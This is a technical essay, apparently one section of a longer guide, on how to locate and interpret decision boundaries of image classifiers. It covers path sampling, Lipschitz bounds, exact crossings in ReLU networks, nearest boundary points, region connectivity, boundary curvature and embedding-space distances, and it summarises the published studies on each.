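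Bisection works because the margin is continuous. If it is positive at one end of an interval and negative at the other, it must be zero somewhere between them. But it may cross zero three times, and bisection then finds only one of the crossings. Paiton and colleagues also used bisection, to measure the distance from test images to the boundary in 100 random directions within each subspace they studied. If the label changes and changes back along one of those directions, bisection can skip the nearer crossings and overestimate the distance. They excluded directions that reached the boundary only after pixel values had left their valid range. A pixel path avoids that problem because a blend of two photographs always has valid pixel values.

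### What a grid can miss

Two neighbouring grid points can have the same label even though the label changes and changes back between them. To rule this out, we need a limit on how fast the margin can change. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance in pixel space and the path has length D, then it can change by at most L·D·Δt over a step of Δt.

Let m₁ and m₂ be the margins at two neighbouring points, both positive, and let m be the margin at a point between them, a distance s in t from the first. Then

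m ≥ m₁ − L·D·s and m ≥ m₂ − L·D·(Δt − s)

Adding the two inequalities and halving the result gives

m ≥ (m₁ + m₂ − L·D·Δt)/2

If m₁ + m₂ is more than L·D·Δt, the margin stays positive, so there is no crossing. The same argument works for two negative margins, using their absolute values.

In this invented example, the margins are 2.9, 1.2, 0.3, 0.4 and −0.8 at t = 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and L·D = 20. Each step is 0.1 long, so the absolute margins at its ends must add up to more than 20 × 0.1 = 2.

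| Interval | Sum of absolute margins | Lowest possible margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 4.1 | 1.05 | No crossing |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.25 | May hide two crossings |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.65 | May hide two crossings |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.2 | Already negative at 0.6 | At least one crossing |

Judging by the grid labels alone, the class changes once, between 0.5 and 0.6. The analyst tests the two doubtful intervals at their midpoints, which halves the steps and lowers the threshold to 1. Suppose the margin at 0.35 is 0.8. The margins at the ends of the two half-intervals then sum to 2.0 and 1.1, both above 1, so the path has no crossing between 0.3 and 0.4. If the margin at 0.45 is −0.1, the label changes twice between 0.4 and 0.5, and the path has at least three crossings.

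The check can never rule out further crossings in the intervals right next to a crossing, because the margins there are close to zero. If the margin passes through zero at a tenth of the maximum rate, about four and a half steps on each side stay doubtful, however short the steps are. A finer grid therefore shortens the doubtful stretch but doesn't remove it.

With more than two classes, the analyst can apply the check to the leading class's margin over the runner-up, provided that L bounds the slope of the leading class's margin over every other class. L is too small if the margins recorded at two neighbouring points differ by more than L·D·Δt. The steepest slope on the grid gives only a lower limit for L, since the margin may be steeper between the points.

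### How hard L is to obtain

The smallest valid L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. A simple upper bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. For a network of 20 layers that can each double a difference, this gives 2²⁰, or about a million. If the true constant were 20, the bound would require a grid some 50,000 times finer than necessary. The product is too large because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, call this bound loose and overly pessimistic.

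*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every such network. Approximation is hard too. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor much smaller than the number of inputs. This result covers two common distance measures, neither of them Euclidean. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that guaranteeing an estimate within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks, including under Euclidean distance.

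These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be easier. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) obtained bounds that nearly matched the true constant for networks trained on handwritten digits. It identified only two other methods that gave useful bounds for fully connected networks with more than two hidden layers. Latorre and colleagues developed a method that produces increasingly tight bounds and tested it on networks with random weights and on digit classifiers, which are much simpler than a vision transformer with a thousand classes.

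Researchers therefore often use grids that aren't guaranteed to catch every crossing. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026), for example, constructs surfaces meant to stay inside one class and checks the label at stored points and grid samples. An analyst without a useful L can keep doubling the number of grid points until no new crossings appear, which makes a missed crossing less likely but doesn't rule it out.

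### Exact crossings in piecewise-linear networks

An analyst does not need a grid for a network built only from linear and ReLU layers. A ReLU layer replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone, so each logit in such a network follows a chain of straight segments along any straight line of inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm called ExactLine that finds every point where two segments meet. A linear layer maps a line to another line, and a ReLU layer can bend it only where a coordinate passes through zero. ExactLine cuts the line at those points and passes each piece to the next layer. Every logit is linear on each final piece, so the t* formula gives the crossings exactly.

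Their small example takes a person's age and income as inputs and outputs a loan-approval score and a premium. As the person goes from age 20 and $30,000 a year to age 30 and $50,000, the two values entering the ReLU layer change from −1 to 2 and from 4 to −2. They cross zero at t = 1/3 and t = 2/3 respectively, which divides the line into three pieces. If the two outputs were instead the logits of two classes, the margin of the first over the second would be −2 at t = 1/3 and 1 at t = 2/3, so the logits would tie at t = 0.56. Applying the formula to the ends of the whole line would give 0.67.

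Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" inside a longer stretch of "weak left" along one line of situations, which evenly spaced samples had missed. ExactLine often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. For three CIFAR-10 networks, lines from a black image to a test image had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. The method also handles max-pooling layers, but not smooth activation functions, so it doesn't work on most vision transformers.

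### Lines between ships and planes

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) used straight paths to study a small network that tells ships from planes in CIFAR-10. The network has 12 hidden layers and a smooth activation function, and it takes 200 wavelet coefficients as input instead of pixels. These coefficients describe patterns of different sizes and positions in the image. The network labeled 84.05% of the test images correctly. They say that using more coefficients, or adding boundary points to the training data, could raise this to nearly 95%.

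Most lines between two images resembled the paper's simplest example, in which both images lie far from the boundary and the line crosses it once. The paper also shows five lines that behave differently, some with several crossings, but these were chosen by hand as atypical. Multiple crossings were more common between test images than between training images. The paper gives no frequencies, so the size of the majority is unknown.

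A network with only two classes is also the easiest case for a path probe. A line from an image labeled "ship" to one labeled "plane" must cross the boundary an odd number of times, and no third class can appear along it. Zhang and colleagues' ten-class networks, however, predicted unrelated classes for blends.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary choose their grid spacing using the Lipschitz constant, which they say shows how short the steps must be for the output to change almost linearly between neighbouring points. But the constant limits how much the output can change, not how sharply it can bend. They report neither the constant nor the spacing, so a reader can't apply the step-size check to their lines.

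### The closest boundary point

A crossing at t on a pixel path of length D lies a distance tD from the first image. The closest boundary point can't be farther away than that, but it may be much nearer in another direction. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched for the closest point by minimising the distance from the image, while requiring that the two classes have equal probability and that no other class have a higher one. Such a search can stop at a point that is only locally the closest, so they ran several optimisation programs, which almost always reached the same point. For fewer than 5% of images, one type of algorithm found a closer point than the others.

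They used these points to test a common shortcut for estimating the distance to the boundary, which divides the margin at the image by its slope there and assumes that the slope stays constant. For boundaries closer than 0.01, in the units of their input space, the shortcut underestimated the distance by a factor of about 2. For more distant boundaries, the factor could reach 20 or more.

The direction of steepest slope was more useful than the distance estimate. Following it until the label changed gave a distance that averaged 1.06 times the distance to the closest boundary point. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call the direction unreliable because it often points well away from the closest point and because, for 7% of images, it left the range of valid pictures before reaching the boundary. But an average excess of 6% is small for a distance estimate, and searching along the direction takes little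 compute.

They also compared their search with an attack that looks within a fixed distance of the original for the altered image most strongly labeled as the wrong class. For one picture, the attack's image was 0.494 away, while the closest boundary point was 0.178 away. The attack isn't designed to find the nearest boundary point, so the distance to an adversarial image can be much larger than the distance to the boundary.

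### Whether the ship region is star-shaped

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary then drew a line between every pair of correctly classified ship images in the test set. The network labeled every point "ship" on 89% of the lines. Each image was joined to at least 220 others by such lines, and every pair was connected by a path of one or more of them.

If the grid labels are right, the 11% show that the ship region is not convex. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary go further and say the results indicate a star-shaped region. A region is star-shaped if it has a centre from which the straight line to every other point in the region stays inside it. Squares and five-pointed stars are both star-shaped.

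The reported connections don't establish that such a centre exists, because a region without one could give percentages like those for the ships. One example is a disc with a small hole in the middle. Most pairs of points in it have an unobstructed straight line between them, nearly every point is directly connected to most of the others, and a few lines are enough to join any pair. But the disc is not star-shaped, because from any point the hole blocks the straight lines to the points directly behind it.

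A better test would look for one ship image with direct lines to all the others, using the table of connections that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary already built. Finding one would support the claim for the sampled ship images, though not for every image that the network labels "ship". Failing to find one wouldn't refute the claim, since the centre could be an image outside the test set. The average of all the ship images would be a natural candidate for the centre.

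### Comparing the two crossing points

The recorded embeddings also show where the centroid rule changes class on the same path. On the earlier embedding path from (5, 1, 0) to (1, 4, 2), the head switches from A to B at t = 0.571, the cosine centroid rule at 0.609, and the Euclidean centroid rule at 0.614. Between 0.571 and 0.609, the head predicts B while both centroid rules still predict A.

The path is 5.39 units long, so the head's crossing and the Euclidean crossing are about 0.23 units apart in embedding space. This distance is measured along one path. The distance between the two boundaries varies from place to place because they meet at an angle.

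The null space can also change the gap. Changing the second embedding to (1, 4, 10) leaves the head's crossing at 0.571 but moves the Euclidean one to 0.355, so the centroid rule now switches first. If the second embedding is (1, 4, 2.81), both rules switch at 0.571, even though their planes still meet at about 31 degrees. Matching crossings on one path are therefore weak evidence that the boundaries match. An analyst needs signed gaps from many pairs of images to tell a consistent shift in one direction from scatter in both.

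On a pixel path, a gap in t is harder to interpret because the embedding doesn't move at a constant rate, and a gap of 0.01 can cover a large distance where it moves quickly. The head's margin at the centroid rule's crossing avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the images are spaced along the path. In the running example, the margin of A over B at t = 0.614 is −0.30, so the head gives B a probability of 57% where the embedding is equally far from both centroids in Euclidean distance.

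### How fast the embedding changes

Dividing the distance between neighbouring embeddings on the path by Δt gives the speed at which the embedding changes. If the speed peaks where the label changes, the network separates neighbouring images more near the boundary than well inside a class.

Psychologists have studied a similar effect in people, called categorical perception. Speakers of American English can tell a "ba" from a "da" more easily than they can tell apart two versions of "ba" that differ physically by the same amount. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, looked for the same pattern in neural networks. They generated sequences of images that changed gradually from one example to another and measured the cosine distance between the network's responses to neighbouring images.

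Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal produced one sequence that turned a handwritten 4 into a 9. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, because blending the pixels would only have superimposed the two digits. In a classifier with two hidden layers, the distances were roughly constant before training. After training, they had a clear peak where the label changed. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal then averaged many sequences in a three-layer network, aligning them at their crossing points. All three layers had a peak, which was stronger in the deeper layers.

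They also trained a deeper network to distinguish cats from dogs, with about 95% accuracy. Each test sequence went from a dog to a cat, then to a second cat, a second dog and back to the first dog, so two of the four stretches crossed the class boundary and two stayed within a class. In the last hidden layer, neighbouring images differed strongly only where the label changed. In the early layers, one of the largest changes came when a tongue appeared in the picture. The tongue also changed the pixels a lot, so this early-layer change reflects the images rather than the classes.

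The comparisons with the untrained network and the within-class stretches therefore matter. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), which studies how language models represent numbers around changes in digit count, similarly distinguishes between representations stretched at a boundary because the model learned the categories and those stretched because the input itself changes abruptly there. On a generated path, an analyst should compare the speed of the embedding with the size of the pixel change at each step, because that change can vary, whereas every step on a pixel path changes the pixels by the same total distance.

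### Why the peak may miss the boundary

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain the effect with two quantities. The first, F_cat, measures how quickly the true class probabilities change along the path. The second, F_code, measures how sensitive the network's internal response is to the same small change, given some random noise in that response. For a wide layer with little noise, they show that the information about the class lost in the layer is approximately

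½ × the average of F_cat / F_code

Training that reduces this loss should therefore make F_code large wherever F_cat is large, which means making the response most sensitive where the class probabilities change fastest. For two classes,

F_cat = p(1 − p)·(dm/dx)²

where x is the position along the path, p is the true probability of one class and m is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is largest on the true boundary, where p = 0.5. If m changes at a constant rate, F_cat peaks there too. If m is steeper on one side, the peak moves towards that side.

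Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) worked out this shift in *Category learning in deep neural networks*. For two classes with normal distributions, the peak moves towards the class with the greater variance. They describe the shift as typically small, but it depends on how much the classes overlap. Two of their one-dimensional examples have class means at −1 and 1. With standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, their formulas give a boundary at −0.09 and a peak at about 0.01, a shift of 5% of the distance between the means. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak at 0.81, a shift of 28%. An analyst should therefore locate the boundary from the logits and treat the speed peak as a separate measurement.

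In the same paper, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested whether cosine distance is a fair substitute for F_code, which is hard to compute in deep networks. On a sequence of 31 images from a 4 to a 9, the two curves, averaged over ten training runs, were nearly identical apart from scale. The network was small, and the noise was independent across its units. They note that they could not easily make the same check with correlated noise.

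In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, a separate group (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied how a network's internal map stretches small regions of its input space and found a related effect. According to the abstract of a later version, *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*, very wide networks with random weights stretch the space in a highly symmetric way, and training on a classification task breaks this symmetry by magnifying areas along the decision boundaries. The abstract reports the effect in deep image classifiers and in networks trained without labels. This supports the general pattern, but a network can magnify an area without stretching it along the chosen path.

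### Peaks without categories

Cosine distance can also produce a peak unrelated to the classes. On the straight embedding path from (5, 1, 0) to (1, 4, 2), the embedding moves at a constant Euclidean speed, but its direction from the origin changes fastest where the line passes closest to the origin, at t = 0.586. For small steps of equal length, the cosine distance between neighbours there is about 2.6 times the distance at the start of the path and 1.7 times the distance at the end. This peak is very close to the head's crossing at 0.571, but it does not depend on the head's weights.

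The same thing can happen on a pixel path if embeddings are shorter near the middle of the path, perhaps because blending lowers contrast. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's comparison with an untrained network makes this explanation less likely for their results, although training could also have changed the embeddings' lengths. Plotting Euclidean speed and embedding length alongside cosine distance would show whether length is the cause.

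Even a peak in Euclidean speed may not affect the label. The margin's rate of change is

dm_ij/dt = (w_i − w_j)·dz/dt

so it depends only on movement perpendicular to the boundary. In the running example, an embedding that moves quickly from (3, 2, 1) to (3, 2, 4) produces a large peak in speed while the margin stays at 1. If the speed peaks and the margin hardly changes, the network is responding to a difference between the images that doesn't help it choose between the two classes.

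## What one path misses about the boundary

A search along a path between two photographs can locate a boundary crossing to within a ten-thousandth of the path's length, but that crossing is a single point on a very large surface. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so the boundary in pixel space has 3,071 dimensions. A path from one photograph crosses it at a few points, and which points those are depends on the photograph at the other end.

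### The crossing and the closest point

In the toy encoder with two pixel values, the boundary is the parabola q = p², and the picture (2, 1) belongs to class A. A straight path from it to (0, 1), in class B, crosses the boundary after a distance of 1. A path to (2, 7), also in class B, crosses at (2, 4), after a distance of 3. The closest boundary point, at about (1.17, 1.36), is 0.91 from the picture and lies on neither path.

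The gap can be far larger in a real image space. Suppose the boundary is flat and its closest point is a distance d away. A path at an angle φ to the perpendicular then reaches the boundary after a distance of

d / cos φ

For images with n pixel values, the cosine between a random direction and the perpendicular to the boundary is typically about 1/√n. With 3,072 values, that is 1/55, so a random path towards the boundary is typically about 55 times as long as the shortest one. With the 150,528 values of a common ImageNet input, the factor is about 388.

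The direction from one photograph to another isn't random, so φ has to be measured. The gradient of the margin at the crossing is perpendicular to the boundary there, and one backward pass through the network gives it. If the crossing lies tD from the first image, the plane that touches the boundary at the crossing lies

tD·cos φ

from that image. For a crossing 7 units away and a cosine of 0.05, the plane is only 0.35 away. The boundary may bend before it gets that close, so 0.35 is a rough guess at the closest distance, but it is a warning not to use 7.

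### Detours that keep the label

A straight path between two images of roses can pass through another class, as though the network had two separate regions for roses. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested for separate regions by looking for another path that stays within the class. Their algorithm first tries the straight line between two images with the same label. If the line leaves the class, the algorithm takes the midpoint and, if its label is wrong, makes the smallest change it can find that corrects the label. It then repeats this process on each half of the path until every sampled point has the right label.

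Fawzi and colleagues ran the algorithm on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, with 1,000 pairs of points in each of three settings. In the first, both points were ordinary photographs with the same label. In the second, one point was a photograph and the other was a picture of something else, altered so that the network gave it the photograph's label. The third setting replaced the altered picture with random noise altered in the same way. The algorithm found a path for every pair, and they conclude that each class has a single connected region.

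The evidence does not rule out pairs with no path between them. If 0.3% of pairs had none, 1,000 random pairs would still all succeed about 5% of the time, and the algorithm checks labels only at sampled points. The result for noise also shows that a connected region labeled "puma" can extend from photographs of pumas to altered noise, so membership in it is poor evidence that two pictures have anything recognisable in common.

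Connected regions can still be far from convex. A random blend of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while blends of five or more usually lost it. These figures are for single blends, so fewer than 80% of whole lines may stay inside the class. Because the head's regions in embedding space are convex and the regions in image space are not, the network may label the pixel average of many rose photographs differently from the rose centroid.

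### Filling loops with surfaces

Two detours between the same pair of images form a loop, and that loop might surround a hole in the region. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün tested for such holes. A region is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A flat disc is simply connected, but a ring is not, because a loop around the hole can't shrink to a point without crossing the hole.

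They took four images with the same predicted label, joined them into a loop with the method of Fawzi and colleagues, and tried to fill the loop with a surface whose points all had that label. The first attempt was a patch that blended the four corner images. If any point sampled on a grid had the wrong label, the method split the patch into four, moved any new interior corner with the wrong label into the right class, and tried again, up to 14 times. Very small patches counted as filled if their four corners had the right label.

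The test covered six pretrained ImageNet networks, with one loop for each of the 1,000 labels. All 6,000 loops passed, and none needed more than 10 rounds of splitting.

| Network | Filled without splitting | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 38.6% | 5,198 |
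| Swin-T | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The middle column, which matters most for anyone using blends as a probe, shows that for every network, most simple blends of four images with the same label contained points with some other label. The differences between networks are harder to interpret because each network had its own set of images. For about one class in five, changing the order of the same four images in the loop changed whether the first patch passed, so a result from one arrangement of a few images is not a stable description of a class.

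Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100. In two small trained networks, with test accuracies of about 68%, all 2,000 loops passed. In two untrained networks, 877 of 1,520 loops passed and the other 643 reached the splitting limit. Before any splitting, a typical patch had the right label at 82% of its sampled points in the trained networks and 7% in the untrained ones.

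An untrained network tends to give almost every image the same label, so they first subtracted each class's average logit to get enough variety in the labels. This changes the classifier, and they caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. An unresolved loop also doesn't prove that there is a hole, since a longer search might fill it.

Passing the test also depends on its resolution. The method does not look inside very small patches, and the default threshold for these was half a grey level per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. Swaminathan and Akgün tried the method on an artificial region with a known hole. Loops around the hole stayed unresolved when the hole's radius was at least the threshold, but passed when the radius was half the threshold or less. When they sampled two accepted surfaces more densely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label, all inside very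 small patches. They therefore claim only that the results are consistent with simply connected regions at the tested resolution.

Even a perfect test of this kind would miss some enclosed regions. A solid ball with a hollow centre is simply connected, because any loop in it can slide around the hollow and shrink to a point. Likewise, a pocket of "tulip" completely surrounded by "rose" would not stop a loop of roses from shrinking, although a straight path through the pocket would change label twice.

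### Directions in which the boundary is close

Connected regions can still have a boundary that runs very near every photograph. To measure how near, Paiton and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and searched for the smallest change to each image that would alter its label. They then searched for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, then one perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50 directions per image. The search may not find the smallest change, so its distances are upper limits on the true ones.

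Their appendix lists accuracy after changes of various lengths along the first ten directions. Dividing each figure by the network's accuracy on unaltered images gives the percentage of test images that keep their label. Lengths are Euclidean, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Length of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
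|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

In the ordinarily trained network, a change of length 0.25 was enough to relabel nearly every image along the first direction and 89% of them along the tenth. Spread evenly over the image, this is about one grey level per pixel value. Two photographs whose pixel values differ by a root-mean-square of 0.25 are 13.9 apart. If the label changes halfway between them, the boundary crossing is 6.9 from each photograph, nearly 28 times the length of the change that relabels almost any image along the first direction.

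The boundary was also close in directions between these 50. When Paiton and colleagues combined the directions at random, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more of them. In a repeatability check on one image, random combinations of all 50 reached the boundary at an average distance of 0.093. The averages exclude out-of-range directions, which could make up more than half of those tried in the ordinary network. Paiton and colleagues take the results as evidence against the idea that only a few sharp spikes of the boundary come close to an image.

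Fifty directions are still under 2% of the 3,072. The boundary can therefore be close in a sizeable set of directions and far away in most others, which fits the observation that random noise rarely changes a label. Modas (2022) connects this to what the network has learned. His thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, reports that deep classifiers strongly tend to become invariant to features that do not help distinguish the classes. The boundary would then be far away in the directions of those features.

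The class beyond the closest boundary can also differ from the class at the other end of a path. In one of Paiton and colleagues' examples, small changes to photographs of ships made the network label them "car". A path from a ship to a plane may cross directly from "ship" to "plane" and miss the nearby "car" region. Adversarial training increased the variety of classes near the images for eight of the ten labels in their main network, but for only six in a larger one.

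Distances to the boundary also change during training. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) estimated the closest distance for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after each pass through the data. In small networks trained on simple images, the average distance jumped after the first pass and then drifted downwards, even while test error was still falling. Adversarial training kept the distances larger and weakened the decline. Mickisch and colleagues considered overfitting and a lack of capacity as explanations, but their results fit neither well.

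### Where the boundary bends

A crossing and a closest point differ in distance, and the boundary may also have a different shape at each. Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature at the closest boundary points they could find for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, in two networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. The curved directions were largely the same across images, so the team could estimate them from 100 training images and confirm them on other images.

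They then took the 200 most strongly shared curved directions and measured how much of various changes lay along them:

| Direction | Share of length in LeNet | Share of length in NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| From one image to another | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Small change that alters the label | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Squaring these numbers gives the share of squared length that lies in the 200 directions. In LeNet, that share was about 41% for a label-changing alteration, 1% for the difference between two photographs, and about 6% for random directions, as expected for 200 directions out of 3,072. An image-to-image path therefore moves along these sensitive directions even less than noise does. Noise confined to them also changed LeNet's labels much more often than equally strong noise perpendicular to them.

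The curvature measurement should be treated with caution. The text describes the average curvature near ordinary images as negative, but a table gives it as positive for 97% and 94% of them. The formula also uses a matrix that removes the direction perpendicular to the boundary only if the margin's gradient has length 1, and it does not normalize the gradient. This omission may be only a slip in notation, but Paiton and colleagues note it again in later work by one of the co-authors and derive a formula that avoids it.

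Paiton and colleagues measured lower boundary curvature between pairs of test images, so crossings on image-to-image paths overrepresent the flatter parts of the boundary. Measuring curvature only at these crossings would probably underestimate how much the boundary bends near the images.

A boundary with low mean curvature may still not be flat. For example, curvatures of 5 in one direction and −5 in another average to zero, as on a saddle.

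Searching for the closest boundary point also limits the curvature that can be found. If that point is a distance d from the image, no part of the boundary can lie inside the sphere of radius d around the image. The boundary at that point can therefore curve around the image with a curvature of at most 1/d, which is 10 at d = 0.1, but there is no limit on how sharply it can curve away. This may account for some of the negative average near ordinary images, although the published results do not show how much. The limit does not apply to a crossing on a path to another photograph.

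Adversarial training flattened the boundary most strongly near the images, so crossings in an adversarially trained network may better indicate the boundary's shape near a photograph. They still overstate the photograph's distance from the boundary, because the closest boundary point is still much nearer to it than most other photographs are.

### Distances in embedding space

The closest point is much easier to find in the last hidden layer, where the boundaries are flat. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) calculates it for a CIFAR-10 network with 64-dimensional embeddings by minimising the distance to a point where two classes tie and no third class has a higher logit. It also requires every coordinate to be non-negative, as this network's embeddings always are. This problem is convex, so a solver can find the global minimum.

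The first test image, a cat, was 2.55 from its closest boundary, the one with "bird". The other eight boundaries were between 2.63 and 3.85 away. The embeddings of 437 training images and 69 other test images were within 2.55 of the cat's embedding, so the head must classify all of them as cats.

Yousefzadeh compared these distances with the distance to the convex hull of the training set, which consists of every weighted average of the training embeddings. The cat was 0.51 from the hull. All the test images lay outside the hull, but 78.3% of them were closer to it than to any decision boundary. He reports the reverse in pixel space, where the boundaries are very close and the hull is far away. Moving each test image to the nearest point of the pixel-space hull cut accuracy from over 90% to 33%, but doing the same in embedding space did not change accuracy.

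The hull includes averages of embeddings from different classes, so decision boundaries run through it, and an embedding close to the hull can also be close to a boundary. Distance to the hull is a better measure of how familiar an embedding is than of how safely it sits inside a class. One test image showed a bird with parallel wires above and below it, and its embedding was 2.14 from the hull and 0.37 from a boundary. After Yousefzadeh edited out the wires, the embedding was 0.61 from the hull and 1.23 from a boundary.

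The two spaces differ because the encoder does not preserve distances. A tiny pixel change in a sensitive direction can move an embedding a long way. Yousefzadeh also constructed a picture whose embedding was the cat's closest boundary point, and it looked very different from the original photograph. The closest boundary point in embedding space therefore does not show the smallest pixel change needed to reach the boundary, and an analyst has to state which space a distance refers to.

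He proposes treating any image whose embedding is extremely close to a boundary as a likely attack. One altered image was 0.0001 from a boundary, compared with 2.49 for the original. But an attack that stops as soon as the label changes will always leave the image just past the boundary. The test would be less effective against an attack that pushed the image further into the wrong class.

### Planes and repeated training runs

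A plane through three images shows more of the boundary than a line through two. Its points are

x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) + b(x₃ − x₁)

and colouring each one by its predicted label gives a map of the decision regions. Inside the triangle formed by the three images, every point is a blend with valid pixel values. Outside it, some values may leave the valid range. The triangle's edges are the three pixel paths, so the map shows whether their crossings belong to one continuous boundary within the plane or to separate pieces.

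Patches that look separate on the map may be parts of the same region. Fawzi and colleagues often found a slightly curved path that stayed within one region while connecting points that a straight line would have placed in different patches. The map is a two-dimensional plane, so it also omits most of the directions in which the boundary is close.

The plane should pass through real images, because random ones are likely to give a map with little variation. A lemma in the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, by Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), quantifies this for networks whose output changes slowly. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 10 for each unit of root-mean-square change in the pixels. For images with 3,072 values, the output is then within 0.1 of its median for at least 92% of random-noise images. But real classifiers can be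 far more sensitive. If the probability fell from 90% to 50% over a Euclidean distance of 0.25 in pixel space, the limit on the rate of change would have to be at least 89 instead of 10, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

Somepalli and colleagues used maps of decision regions to compare networks. Changing the architecture visibly changed the boundaries. Repeated training runs with the same architecture produced very similar boundaries, especially in wide networks, which have more units in each layer. Both very narrow and very wide networks had highly reproducible boundaries and relatively few decision regions. This implies that some networks of intermediate width were less consistent.

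A crossing can be specific to one training run. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Sarwate (2023) points out that two networks with the same test accuracy can disagree on individual images, which is known as churn. The random starting weights and the order of the training images are among the causes. Sarwate proposes comparing the distributions of logit gaps from different runs, which can reveal differences that accuracy doesn't show.

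Two networks can have the same distribution of crossing points but different boundaries. Suppose the path between one pair of images crosses the first network's boundary at t = 0.3, and the path between another pair crosses it at t = 0.7. If the second network has these values swapped, the distributions are identical even though the crossing points differ for both pairs. Paiton and colleagues' check of five training runs on handwritten digits has a similar limit. The distance from one image to the boundary varied less between runs than distances varied between images in a single run. This supports treating the distances as typical, but the boundary could still be in different places in different runs.

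### Sampling more of the boundary

An analyst who has found one crossing between a rose and a tulip can repeat the search on many pairs. Ten roses and ten tulips give 100 paths. The useful results are the spread of crossing distances, the share of paths with more than one crossing, and the other classes that appear along the paths. The 100 paths share only 20 images, so they are not 100 independent measurements. A bootstrap should resample the roses and tulips, then recompute the results from the paths between the resampled images.

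Each endpoint also needs its own search for the closest boundary point. Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool, which repeats the shortcut of dividing the margin by its slope, taking a step each time, until the label changes. In the toy encoder, the first calculation from (2, 1) gives a distance of 0.73, which is too short. After three steps the method is almost exactly at the boundary, 0.917 from the start, while the true minimum distance is 0.908. The error may be larger in a deep network, but the distance to any boundary point the search finds is an upper limit on the minimum distance. Dividing the crossing distance by this limit shows how much farther the path went than necessary. The class on the other side is also worth recording, because it may not be the tulip.

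A map of a plane can then show both the crossing and the closest boundary point, along with the boundary between them if it stays in the plane. Fawzi and colleagues drew planes that contained both the path to another image and the direction of the smallest label-changing alteration. A grid of 101 by 101 points takes 10,201 evaluations, compared with about 122 for a path with three label changes, so the analyst will probably have to choose a few pairs. Choosing some at random, as well as those with unusual crossings, keeps the maps from showing only the strangest parts of the boundary. If a second training run is available, repeating the same pairs and planes on it will show which crossings move.

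## From a located boundary to an explanation

Suppose an analyst follows a path from a photograph of a cat to one of a dog and finds the point where the label changes. Three claims of increasing strength might follow:

1. **The output claim:** on this path, the network's label changes from "cat" to "dog" at this point.
2. **The resemblance claim:** from this point on, the embedding is more like those of dogs than those of cats.
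3. **The causal claim:** the label changed because a particular visual feature changed, such as the shape of the ears.

A claim that the model's output changes along a path requires the labels on either side of the crossing and a description of the path. A claim that an image resembles one class more than another also requires class centroids, a stated distance measure, and a difference in distance larger than the sampling error. Neither kind of evidence identifies which feature caused the change in label, because many features of the image change together along the path.

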